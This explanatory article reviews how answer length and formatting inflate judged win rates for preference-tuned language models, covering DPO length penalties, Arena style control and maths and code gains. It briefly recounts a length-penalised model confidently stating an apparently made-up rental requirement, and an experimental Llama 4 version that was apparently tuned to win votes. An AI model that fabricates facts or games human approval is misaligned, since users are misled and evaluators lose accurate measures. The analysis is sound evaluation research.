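To compare the two models at equal length, an evaluator should show the judge the supervised and preference-tuned answers side by side, in both orders. They can then fit the AlpacaEval regression to the judge's votes, with the supervised model as the baseline, and predict the win rate with the length term set to zero. The published prompt difficulties were estimated for GPT-4 Turbo, so the evaluator would have to estimate new ones or leave out the difficulty term. It would also help to report the win rate on only the prompts where the two answers differ in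 length by less than, say, 10%, since that requires no regression.

It takes less work to reuse the two existing regressions and subtract one model's coefficients from the other's, prompt by prompt. The terms for GPT-4 Turbo cancel here too. This keeps the information about which prompts are difficult for each model, but it still relies on votes that compare each model with a third.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports two kinds of win rate that are easy to confuse: one against the model's own starting point and one against a fixed opponent. After PPO training, a supervised Llama-3-8B model won 56.25% of the time against its starting point on MT-Bench, as scored by a judge. On AlpacaEval, the same model had a raw win rate of 9.5% and a length-controlled win rate of 5.5%. The text describes the AlpacaEval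 figures as win rates over the starting model, but the table's caption names GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent. The caption is almost certainly right, because a model that beats its starting point 56% of the time on one benchmark would be unlikely to beat it only 9.5% of the time on another.

The MT-Bench figure of 56.25% is more relevant here, but it isn't corrected for length. Its margin of error is about eight points, so it is compatible with no improvement.

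### A large gain with shorter answers

Huang and colleagues also tested their models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical requests, comparing the models' answers with those of an early version of GPT-4. For this benchmark they report the average answer length in tokens. All the tuned models in the table start from the supervised Llama-3 model. CPO, KTO, ORPO and SLiC-HF are other ways of training directly on preference data.

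| Model | Win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 9.9% | 1,254 |
| DPO | 38.5% | 921 |
| SimPO | 47.0% | 796 |
| AttentionPO | 49.7% | 1,157 |
| CPO | 36.0% | 1,588 |
| DPO with a length penalty | 28.7% | 731 |
| KTO | 18.3% | 516 |
| ORPO | 17.3% | 594 |
| SLiC-HF | 13.1% | 556 |

DPO nearly quadrupled the win rate while making the answers about a quarter shorter. A judge that favours long answers would have lowered DPO's win rate, so greater length can't explain the gain. Repeating the evaluation three times gave almost the same win rates. Across the 13 models for which Huang and colleagues list lengths, the correlation between average length and win rate is only about 0.05.

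However, the supervised model's average of 1,254 tokens is suspiciously high. Huang and colleagues allowed answers of up to 2,048 tokens and had the models always choose the most probable next token. With that setting, weaker models often repeat themselves until they reach the limit. If about half of the answers ran to the limit and the rest averaged 500 tokens, the overall average would be about 1,254.

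The AlpacaEval results support this. The length correction doubled the supervised model's score there, which suggests that its answers were mostly shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's. AlpacaEval's prompts are easier, and Huang and colleagues sampled tokens at random and penalised repetition slightly, which makes endless loops less likely. So the supervised model probably isn't long-winded in general, and something specific to Arena-Hard made its answers long.

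If so, some of DPO's gain on Arena-Hard may come from learning when to stop. This helps users, though better decoding settings or better supervised data might achieve it without preference data. But stopping earlier doesn't seem to raise win rates much by itself. KTO, ORPO and SLiC-HF all cut the average answer by more than half, and their win rates rose by only 3 to 8 points, compared with 29 for DPO. These methods also changed the answers in other ways, so this is a rough estimate of the effect of shorter answers.

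AttentionPO comes closest to a comparison at equal length. Its answers are 8% shorter than the supervised model's on average, and it wins about 40 points more. But similar averages may hide large differences in length on individual prompts. If half of the supervised answers are short and the other half repeat endlessly, few of them are as long as AttentionPO's answer to the same prompt. Checking this would require the lengths of individual answers.

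The Instruct model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 37.6% to 54.0% after DPO, even though its average answer shortened from 580 tokens to 533.

### Why DPO often makes answers longer

DPO shortened answers in that test, but it often lengthens them. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human preferences, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

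A difference of 5% to 8% in the data therefore became a difference of about 100% in the model's answers. To find out why, Park and colleagues examined DPO's implicit reward, β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ), which measures how much more likely training has made an answer. This reward had little or no correlation with length for answers in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance for answers the trained model wrote. They conclude that the model extrapolates a length bias that is barely visible in the kind of answer it was trained on and becomes strong when it writes longer answers, of lengths that were rare in training.

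Part of that pattern, though, follows from calculating the implicit reward as a sum over tokens. When a model writes its own answers, each token adds zero or more on average, because the model tends to pick tokens whose probability training has raised. Longer answers therefore tend to have higher totals even if training taught the model nothing about length. This makes the 30% to 46% weaker evidence for the proposed explanation, but it doesn't cast doubt on the doubling.

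Li and colleagues studied an ordinary reward model whose training data had preferred answers that were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). The model still tended to score longer answers higher on a separate benchmark, with a correlation of 0.53 between length and score. Some of that correlation may reflect better content, but the result suggests that balancing average lengths in the training data is not enough to prevent a length bias.

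### Adding a length penalty to DPO

Researchers using PPO can subtract a length penalty from the reward. DPO has no explicit reward to subtract it from, so Park and colleagues put the penalty into the original objective and worked out what it does to the DPO loss. With a penalty of α per token, the quantity to maximise is

E[ r(x, y) − α|y| − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ]

This is the usual objective with r(x, y) − α|y| in place of r(x, y), so it has the same kind of exact solution:

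π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( (r(x, y) − α|y|)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + α|y| + β log Z(x)

As in ordinary DPO, the term with Z(x) cancels. The penalty doesn't, because the two answers usually have different lengths. Training therefore minimises the average of

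−log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ] + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) )

The formula differs from ordinary DPO only in its last term. When the preferred answer is longer, this term attributes part of the preference to length, so the model learns less from that pair.

Suppose α is 0.01 and training has just begun, so both logarithms are zero. The influence of a pair is then proportional to σ(−α(|y_w| − |y_l|)). This factor is 0.50 if the two answers are equally long, 0.27 if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. With a 100-token difference, a pair in which the shorter answer was preferred therefore has 2.7 times as much influence as one in which the longer answer was preferred.

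With the penalty, average lengths stayed much closer to the supervised model's. To measure quality, Park and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 256 of each model's answers with the preferred answers from the dataset. Adding the penalty at a fixed β barely changed the win rate, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers.

Ordinary DPO with a high β, which keeps the model close to its starting point, produced answers about as long as those from DPO with a low β and a length penalty. The models trained with the penalty had win rates close to 20 points higher on dialogue and 15 points higher on summaries. Since the lengths matched, the extra training must have changed something besides length that improved the results when GPT-4 judged the answers.

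That comparison is between two preference-tuned models, one trained more weakly than the other, so it doesn't measure the gain over the supervised baseline. The weakly trained model is probably somewhat better than the supervised one. If so, the full gain at equal length would be larger than 15 to 20 points, but the experiment doesn't show this.

A smaller experiment in the appendix does include the supervised baseline. Park and colleagues trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback and scored it on MT-Bench, where a judge rates each answer from 1 to 10.

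| Model | First turn: score | First turn: tokens | Second turn: score | Second turn: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 6.84 | 258 | 5.00 | 247 |
| DPO | 7.14 | 292 | 5.81 | 260 |
| DPO with length penalty | 7.29 | 295 | 5.71 | 243 |

On the second turn, the model trained with the penalty scored 0.71 points higher than the supervised model, and its answers were slightly shorter. The exact size of this gain is uncertain because there were only 80 questions, but length can't be the reason for it.

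The penalty also changed how training progressed. Ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the dialogue data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the supervised model's. After that, its answers kept getting longer but didn't win more often. With the penalty, the win rate rose steadily over two passes and ended higher, with answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that length is the easiest thing for DPO to learn and that learning it gets in the way of learning anything more complicated.

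One of the paper's examples shows that a shorter winning answer isn't necessarily better. A user considering renting a U-Haul truck asks if anyone can drive one. The supervised model answered only "No." The ordinary DPO model wrote a long, confused paragraph that suggested buying a driver's manual on Amazon and praised the environmental benefits of renting. The model with the penalty answered briefly and confidently that renters need at least two and a half years of driving experience, a requirement that seems to be made up. GPT-4 preferred this answer to the one in the dataset.

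### When votes can't separate bias from quality

A fixed penalty requires someone to choose α, and it isn't obvious how large it should be. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, let training estimate the adjustment instead. They count an answer as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer in the pair, and add a bias term to the DPO loss:

−log σ( u + θ(δ_w − δ_l) )

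Here u is the usual DPO difference between the preferred and rejected answers, δ is 1 for a long answer and 0 otherwise, and θ is the annotators' bias towards long answers. Training adjusts θ along with the model. In another version, each annotator has a separate θ.

Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes alone can't determine the overall size of this bias. Adding some amount c to the reward of every long answer and subtracting c from every annotator's θ leaves the formula's predicted votes unchanged. So no number of votes can show whether long answers really are better or the annotators are merely biased towards them. Votes can show only that one annotator likes length more than another does.

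A regression on win rates has the same limit, so researchers have to choose how much of the preference for length to treat as bias. In BA-DPO, the initialization determines this amount. Training starts with θ at zero and the model at its supervised starting point, and in practice θ absorbs most of the shared preference for length.

Ferrara and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset with about 31,000 votes from 227 people. They first fine-tuned two existing chat models on the answers most annotators preferred, and used the resulting models as supervised starting points. The judge was a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters. SamPO, in the last row, is another published attempt to correct DPO's length bias.

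| Model | 8B: tokens | 8B: judge's score | 0.5B: tokens | 0.5B: judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 310 | 4.85 | 289 | −1.34 |
| DPO with length penalty | 317 | 5.73 | 311 | −0.74 |
| BA-DPO | 344 | 6.10 | 341 | −0.66 |
| DPO | 378 | 6.52 | 385 | −0.66 |
| SamPO | 383 | 6.70 | 421 | −0.76 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the judge's ranking exactly matches the order of answer length, so Ferrara and colleagues say they can't separate BA-DPO's lower score from its shorter answers. The score must reflect more than length, though, because BA-DPO's answers are just 2% longer than the supervised model's and it still keeps 0.88 of the 1.67 points that ordinary DPO gained, or slightly over half.

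Formatting doesn't explain the gain that remains at nearly equal length. Ferrara and colleagues also scored the answers after removing all Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text. The supervised model then scored 4.67, the penalised one 5.50 and ordinary DPO 6.18, so the penalised model kept 0.83 points of ordinary DPO's 1.51-point gain. This is one of the few comparisons that hold both length and visible formatting nearly constant. It doesn't control for tone, and the scores come only from a small reward model that may have its own biases.

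The half that disappeared isn't necessarily bias either. Ferrara and colleagues found signs that the penalty had overcorrected. When one answer in a pair was much longer than the other, the penalised model's implicit reward now tended to be higher for the shorter one. They had already reduced α to a quarter of its published value because the original setting cut the smaller model's answers to 138 tokens.

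The results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model are less closely related to answer length. SamPO's answers were by far the longest but scored below DPO's. The penalised model kept 0.60 of DPO's 0.68-point gain with less than a quarter of the extra tokens, although its score has a margin of error of 0.38.

### A case where preference tuning made things worse

Li and colleagues took another approach, called DIR. While the reward model trains on preference pairs, a small second network predicts from the reward model's internal activations which answer in each pair is longer. The reward model's loss includes an extra term that makes this prediction harder, so the reward model should learn to rely less on length. On the benchmark where the ordinary reward model had a correlation of 0.53 with length, DIR reduced it modestly, to 0.47.

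Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PPO with this reward model still produced a model that won 54.3% of Arena-Hard comparisons with the baseline, with answers averaging 679 tokens against the baseline's 754. Meta had already preference-tuned the starting model, so this is again a gain from further tuning.

The team also added the extra term to DPO and compared each tuned model with its starting point on Arena-Hard. Every version lost.

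| Method | Supervised Llama-3-8B: win rate | Tokens | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 38.6% | 437 | 44.1% | 701 |
| DPO with length penalty | 41.0% | 407 | 46.6% | 691 |
| DPO with DIR | 45.3% | 405 | 49.1% | 685 |

As Li and colleagues argue, these numbers show that DIR improves on DPO. But a win rate below 50% also means that the judge preferred the model as it was before preference tuning. The likely reason is that the preference pairs came from a collection of about 11,000 examples designed to make chatbots sound more human, which probably doesn't help with the technical requests that make up most of Arena-Hard.

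Preference tuning produced no gain over supervised tuning in this experiment. The two methods that restrain length reduced the loss while making answers slightly shorter, so DPO's extra tokens evidently weren't helping.

### How much of the gain survives

For each comparison that starts from a supervised model, the next table gives the estimated win rate over that model. The AlpacaEval rows use the conversion from two scores against GPT-4 Turbo. For the results from Ferrara and colleagues, the win rate is the logistic function of the difference in average judge scores, and the last column uses DPO with a length penalty.

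| Comparison | No correction | Allowing for length |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO (Meng and colleagues) | 68% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO (Meng and colleagues) | 80% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B, DPO (Huang and colleagues) | 80% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO (Huang and colleagues) | 82% | 75% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO (Huang and colleagues) | 89% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO (Ferrara and colleagues) | 84% | 71% |
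| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DPO (Ferrara and colleagues) | 66% | 65% |

Preference-tuned models keep between about 60% and 90% of their lead over an even split when length is controlled. These figures are rough. Repeated evaluations of the supervised Llama-3 model gave its length-controlled score a margin of about two points, and that alone would put the 75% for DPO anywhere from 70% to 80%. The 60% to 90% range also excludes the DPO runs by Li and colleagues, in which the tuned model lost.

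The judge accounts for some of the variation. The same supervised Llama-3 model won 3.3% of Arena-Hard comparisons when Meng and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and 9.9% when Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini. A change of judge that triples the baseline's score can easily also change the estimated gain.

The content of the preference data and the length of the preferred answers also matter. For the supervised Llama-3 model, the preferred answers averaged 269 tokens and the rejected ones 235. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meng and colleagues built the pairs from the model's own answers, and the preferred ones were slightly shorter, averaging 357 tokens to the rejected ones' 366. DPO then shortened the Instruct model's answers, and the length correction removed none of the gain from DPO.

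The length of the supervised model's answers probably matters as well. A model that learned from very short examples can gain much more by writing longer answers than one that already answers at length. The contractors' example answers for InstructGPT were far shorter than the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, so length may have contributed more to the early RLHF results than it did in these newer comparisons.

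## Style-controlled rankings from public votes

Most of the comparisons so far used a language model to judge answers to a fixed set of prompts, whereas visitors to public voting sites ask their own questions and judge the answers themselves. The best-known site has published style-adjusted rankings since August 2024, and the adjustment moved one model down 12 places. But these rankings provide only limited evidence about preference tuning, because the sites compare finished products and don't pair preference-tuned models with their supervised baselines.

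### How votes become scores

Chatbot Arena, launched by the research group LMSYS in 2023, later became a company, LMArena, and is now called Arena. As the paper *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes, a visitor asks a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after that don't count towards the ranking.

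Developers can also enter unreleased models under codenames and use the votes to help choose which version to release. Voters' taste in style can therefore affect which version is released, even if the developer never trains on the votes.

The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, then converts each model's strength, β, to the Elo scale by multiplying it by 400/ln 10 and adding a constant.

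### Adding style to the regression

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, which adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

The z's measure how the two answers differ in length (in tokens) and in their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The γ's are the estimated effects of those differences. The regression estimates the β's and γ's together, and the new β's are the style-controlled scores.

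For a feature f, the difference is

z = normalise[ (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B) ]

Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths makes it proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens are about equally long, and their ratio is 20/1,020, or 0.02. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens also differ by 20 tokens, but their ratio is 20/60, or 0.33.

Unlike AlpacaEval's correction, style control uses all the votes to estimate a single length effect shared by all models, so a consistently wordy model is less of a problem. This assumes that extra length has the same effect whichever model writes the answer, and the news-summary ratings from Stiennon and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption.

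### What the coefficients mean

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with the three Markdown features alone, and with length alone.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | not included | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | not included | not included | not included |

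Length has by far the largest coefficient. Lists have a fairly large coefficient when the regression omits length, but adding length reduces it by almost three quarters. Voters' apparent preference for lists was mostly due to answers with lists tending to be longer.

The "normalise" step in the formula also rescales the ratios. *RSI Arena*, which follows Arena's implementation, divides each ratio by its standard deviation across all the votes, so 0.249 is the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference. If two models are otherwise equal, an answer that much longer than its rival has a 56% chance of winning. An answer twice as long as its rival has a ratio of 0.33, so if the standard deviation were 0.3, for example, it would have a 57% chance. Multiplying 0.249 by 0.33 without the rescaling would wrongly give 0.083, or a 52% chance.

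A 56% chance of winning a vote corresponds to a lead of 43 points on the Elo scale. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* computes a ranking without style control from mid-2025 votes, in which only 37 points separate the second model from the tenth. A modest effect of length on each vote can therefore move a model many places if its answers are consistently longer than its rivals'.

The coefficients also vary between groups of voters. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, the length coefficient was 0.169, with a 95% interval from −0.036 to 0.370. In the second round, which used a new set of models, it was 0.394, and the coefficient for bold text fell from 0.223 to about zero. Each round had around a thousand usable votes or fewer. Arena has far more votes, and LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found its coefficients fairly stable over time.

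### Which models moved

The next table shows how the overall ranking changed in August 2024. Models whose scores are too close to separate can share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

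Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, had shared sixth place with much larger models but fell well below them after style control. According to the announcement, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Claude 3 Opus did, but Llama-3.1-405B's overall rank didn't change, though its score may have risen. On hard prompts, Llama-3.1-405B climbed from fourth to third, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second into a tie for first.

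Although length has the largest coefficient, controlling for Markdown alone moved Claude 3 Opus much further than controlling for length alone. The effect on a model's score is roughly the coefficient multiplied by how much the model's style differs from its rivals', so Claude 3 Opus probably used much less Markdown than its rivals without being much briefer.

### Tone and emoji

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone to the regression. It used a Gemini model to classify the chatbot's tone in each conversation, from very negative to very positive.

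| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 |
| Headings | 0.0290 |
| Lists | 0.0201 |
| Bold | 0.0135 |
| Emoji | −0.0039 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 |

Length still has the largest effect. The emoji coefficient is close to zero, although GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred emoji in Zhang and colleagues' matched-pair comparisons. The tone coefficients can't safely be turned into probabilities, because Chen and colleagues don't explain how they scaled the tone labels.

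Chen and colleagues also counted how often each tone won, without adjusting for anything else. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Those figures overstate the effect of cheerfulness if better models tend to be more cheerful. The "negative" category includes slightly dismissive answers, so some of the losing answers may have been refusals. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which the researchers think reflects users who asked the chatbot to insult them.

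Adjusting for style and tone together lowered the ranks of xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7's.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

The experimental Maverick caused a dispute that month because it was not the model Meta had released. LMArena listed it as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of its head-to-head results, added the released version to the site and changed its policies for developers.

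In the mid-2025 ranking without style control, the experimental version was ninth, with 1,067 points, and the released version was outside the top ten. LMArena's analysis of the same period shows that the released version was also included in those votes.

This is the closest the Arena's history comes to showing what tuning for votes can do, since the two versions share a name and a developer. The experimental version fell under style and tone control, which suggests that some of its advantage came from presentation. But its answers may also have differed in content, and the released version was a finished chat model rather than a supervised baseline, so the gap between them doesn't measure the gain from preference tuning.

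### Waiting time as a style feature

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking based on votes that users cast during ordinary conversations. The chat application occasionally asks the user to compare the next answer from their current model with one from another model. It hides which model wrote which answer, and users can decline before seeing either.

Answers 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. (The rest include ties.) Scale AI's regression controls for differences in token count, number of Markdown elements and loading time, and for any advantage to the model that the user was already talking to. The table shows the ranks of some of the 13 models in September 2025.

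| Model | No style control | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 |

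The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the length control. OpenAI's o3 gained from the Markdown control because its API often returned text without Markdown, and Scale AI had decided to show users the raw output. Adjusting for Markdown seems reasonable in this case, because an instruction to format the answer might have fixed the problem. The released version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked last without style control and tied for last with it, though most of its opponents were newer.

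Users preferred slower answers. Scale AI suggests they may associate a longer wait with more careful thought. They may be right, since a model that takes longer on a prompt may have worked on it longer. The control for loading time lowers a model's score in proportion to its usual extra wait, which is why the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell to seventh. If the thinking improved its answers, the control also removed some of the score it earned for quality.

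### Style control in 2026

*RSI Arena* reports that style control, previously an optional view, has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. *RSI Arena*'s own copy of the method adjusts for the original four features, but not for tone or emoji. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records an exception for the search leaderboard, which returned to an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking by default in August 2025 because style had different effects on search answers. Arena's public dataset includes rankings with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents.

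In May 2026, Arena added terms to the same kind of regression to remove two biases unrelated to style. The site had begun turning some ordinary chats into blind comparisons. Voters in these comparisons tended to favour the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if the earlier answers in the conversation came from the same company's models.

*What Wins a Vote?* controlled for headings, lists, bold text, code blocks and emoji in about 137,000 votes from the French public site Compar:IA. Mistral Large (December 2025 version) fell from 3rd to 24th of 116 models, and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 15th, while GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. Yet the models' scores before and after the adjustment correlated at 0.985. Many models have similar scores, so a small change in score can move one past twenty others.

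*What Wins a Vote?* also tests whether style control makes the ranking a better measure of capability, by checking whether the adjusted ranking agrees more closely with outside benchmarks. The comparisons do not show closer agreement. The study recommends publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

### Why the moves don't measure preference tuning

GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Opus come from different companies and differ in size, training data and every stage of tuning. When style control lowers one model's ranking and raises the other's, it shows that their votes were associated with style to different degrees, but not where the style came from. A model can learn from supervised examples to write long answers with many lists, in which case style control would also lower the ranking of its supervised baseline.

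Even as a comparison of products, the analysis is observational, as LMSYS acknowledges. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where showing the working may make the answer both longer and more likely to be right. It proposed randomised trials to measure the effects of length and Markdown. One simple version would give the same model a random length instruction for each answer, although the instruction could also change the content.

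*RSI Arena* removes one of these differences, because all its competitors started from the same Nvidia base model. Ten AI agents each tuned a copy, and people voted on the results alongside Nvidia's own chat version. All ten agents used supervised tuning, and six then added some form of preference tuning. But each agent also chose its own data and methods, so comparing the six with the other four wouldn't isolate the effect of preference tuning either.

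A second round comes closer to a before-and-after test. Each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models narrowed their style-controlled gap to Nvidia's chat model, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. A gain of that size would raise a model's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 54%. Human feedback therefore seems to have improved the models in ways that the measured style features don't explain. But the agents could use the extra time however they liked, so some of the gain may come from more supervised tuning.

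The largest gain in that round, and the hardest to interpret, was by the model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had trained. It went from 207 points behind Nvidia's chat model to 35 behind, as its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Style control should have adjusted for the short answers in the first round, but the length coefficient was much smaller in that round than in the second. If it was too small, the model's first score still included a penalty for brevity, and some of the 172-point gain would be an effect of length that style control had not removed. Answers as short as 61 tokens may well also have left out things people needed.

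Even if a site ranked both a preference-tuned model and its baseline, the difference between their scores could understate how often people would choose the tuned version in a direct comparison. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry scores predict. They argue that people comparing near-copies focus on the few details that differ. This focus could also make small differences in style matter more.

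### Whether style should count

Style control discounts presentation when measuring a model's strength. Nathan Lambert objects to this attitude toward style in *Style and information*, a chapter of Manning's book on RLHF. RLHF had a reputation for being "just style transfer", and Lambert replies that people have always valued style. A good retelling of familiar material can become a bestseller, as *Sapiens* did. Lambert also attributes the high Arena scores of Meta's Llama 3 chat models to their more entertaining personality, and says that RLHF would still have value if it only made models more fun.

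The argument is strongest where style affects how well an answer works. Someone repairing a tap can find the next step more easily in a numbered list than in a paragraph with the same words. Someone who writes to a chatbot after a bad day may want warmth more than information. These users have good reason to vote for the answer with the list or the kinder tone. A style-controlled ranking predicts how they would vote if the answers had the same style, but the answers they actually use will differ in style.

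In the second round of *RSI Arena*, people preferred Nvidia's chat model in 39 of 65 direct comparisons with the model trained by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which they preferred in 18. With style control, the two models' ratings were only 7 points apart, which predicts an almost even split. The raw vote count is probably more useful to someone choosing between the two models.

Lambert's argument is a good reason to keep the raw ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking measures knowledge or reasoning, or that everything voters like is useful to them. Users vote right after reading, before they have tried the repair or checked a claim, so they may favour a list that merely looks organised. The Llama 3 example is based on a common belief about why those models did well, not on an experiment that varied their personality.

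What counts as style is also partly a matter of choice. *What Wins a Vote?* measures vocabulary variety as well as formatting. A one-standard-deviation increase in variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, a larger difference than for bold text or length. Varied vocabulary could be decoration, but it could also come from covering more ground or choosing words more precisely. Adjusting for it may therefore remove more substance than adjusting for bold text does.

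People probably also differ in how much style they want. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) computed separate rankings for 115 active Arena users. Their average correlation with the overall ranking was 0.43 with one rating method and 0.04 with the other. Much of that disagreement could be noise, since some users had cast as few as 25 votes across about 20 models, and the two methods gave such different results from the same votes. But if tastes differ as much as Gârbacea and colleagues believe, a single length coefficient subtracts too much from the scores of models whose users like detail and too little from those whose users only tolerate it.

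## Whether correctness improves along with approval

A maths problem has a right answer however the solution is presented, so accuracy can test preference tuning without depending on a judge's taste. If preference tuning raises accuracy, its benefit can't be only style. Style or persuasion is a likely cause when approval rises but accuracy doesn't, although an answer can also become clearer or more complete without becoming more correct. Researchers have found both patterns, depending mostly on the task and the source of the preferences.

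### Gains in maths and code

*Olmo 3* (2025) gives scores for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI after each stage of training. The Think models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, went through supervised tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The table shows what DPO added to the supervised models.

| Benchmark | 32B: supervised → DPO | 7B: supervised → DPO |
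|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 73.5 → 76.0 | 69.6 → 74.6 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 → 70.7 | 57.6 → 62.7 |
| MATH | 95.6 → 95.9 | 94.4 → 92.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 → 81.9 | 67.8 → 75.1 |
| HumanEvalPlus (programming) | 90.0 → 91.6 | 88.2 → 91.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 → 74.5 | 57.9 → 60.6 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 33.1 → 37.0 | 20.8 → 24.7 |
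| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 85.3 → 85.2 | 74.9 → 74.8 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83.9 → 80.6 | 77.9 → 75.9 |
| IFBench (checkable instructions) | 37.0 → 34.4 | 30.0 → 28.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 69.1 → 78.6 | 43.9 → 50.6 |

The programming gains of 6 and 7 points on LiveCodeBench are far too large to be noise, since repeated evaluations of the same model typically differ by about 0.3 points. DPO may have achieved some of this by making the reasoning longer, but that would still be a gain in correctness. Further supervised tuning on the preferred answers alone lowered performance, while DPO on the pairs raised it, so the model evidently learned something from the contrast with worse answers that it did not learn from more good examples.

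DPO also made both models worse at following checkable instructions, such as a required format, while their AlpacaEval scores rose by 7 to 10 points. After a long run of reinforcement learning, the final 32B model scored 78.1 on AIME 2025 and 68.1 on IFBench, far above the supervised model. But its AlpacaEval score had fallen back to 69.1, the same as after supervised tuning, so AlpacaEval alone would not have shown the improvement.

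DPO brought a smaller gain, of a different kind, in a second project. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models of three sizes to solve reasoning problems using Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. In each preference pair, the preferred attempt had reached the correct answer with a sound use of Z3, while the rejected attempt had either failed or reached the correct answer with weak formal support. Automatic checks determined these preferences, with no judge involved.

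Supervised tuning produced most of the accuracy gain, raising the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy per attempt from 85.6% to 96.0%. DPO added one more point. DPO improved reliability more, raising the share of problems the model solved in all four attempts from 89.2% to 91.7%. The share it solved at least once rose only slightly, from 99.5% to 99.8%. So DPO mainly made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve. It also cut the tokens used per attempt by 7%.

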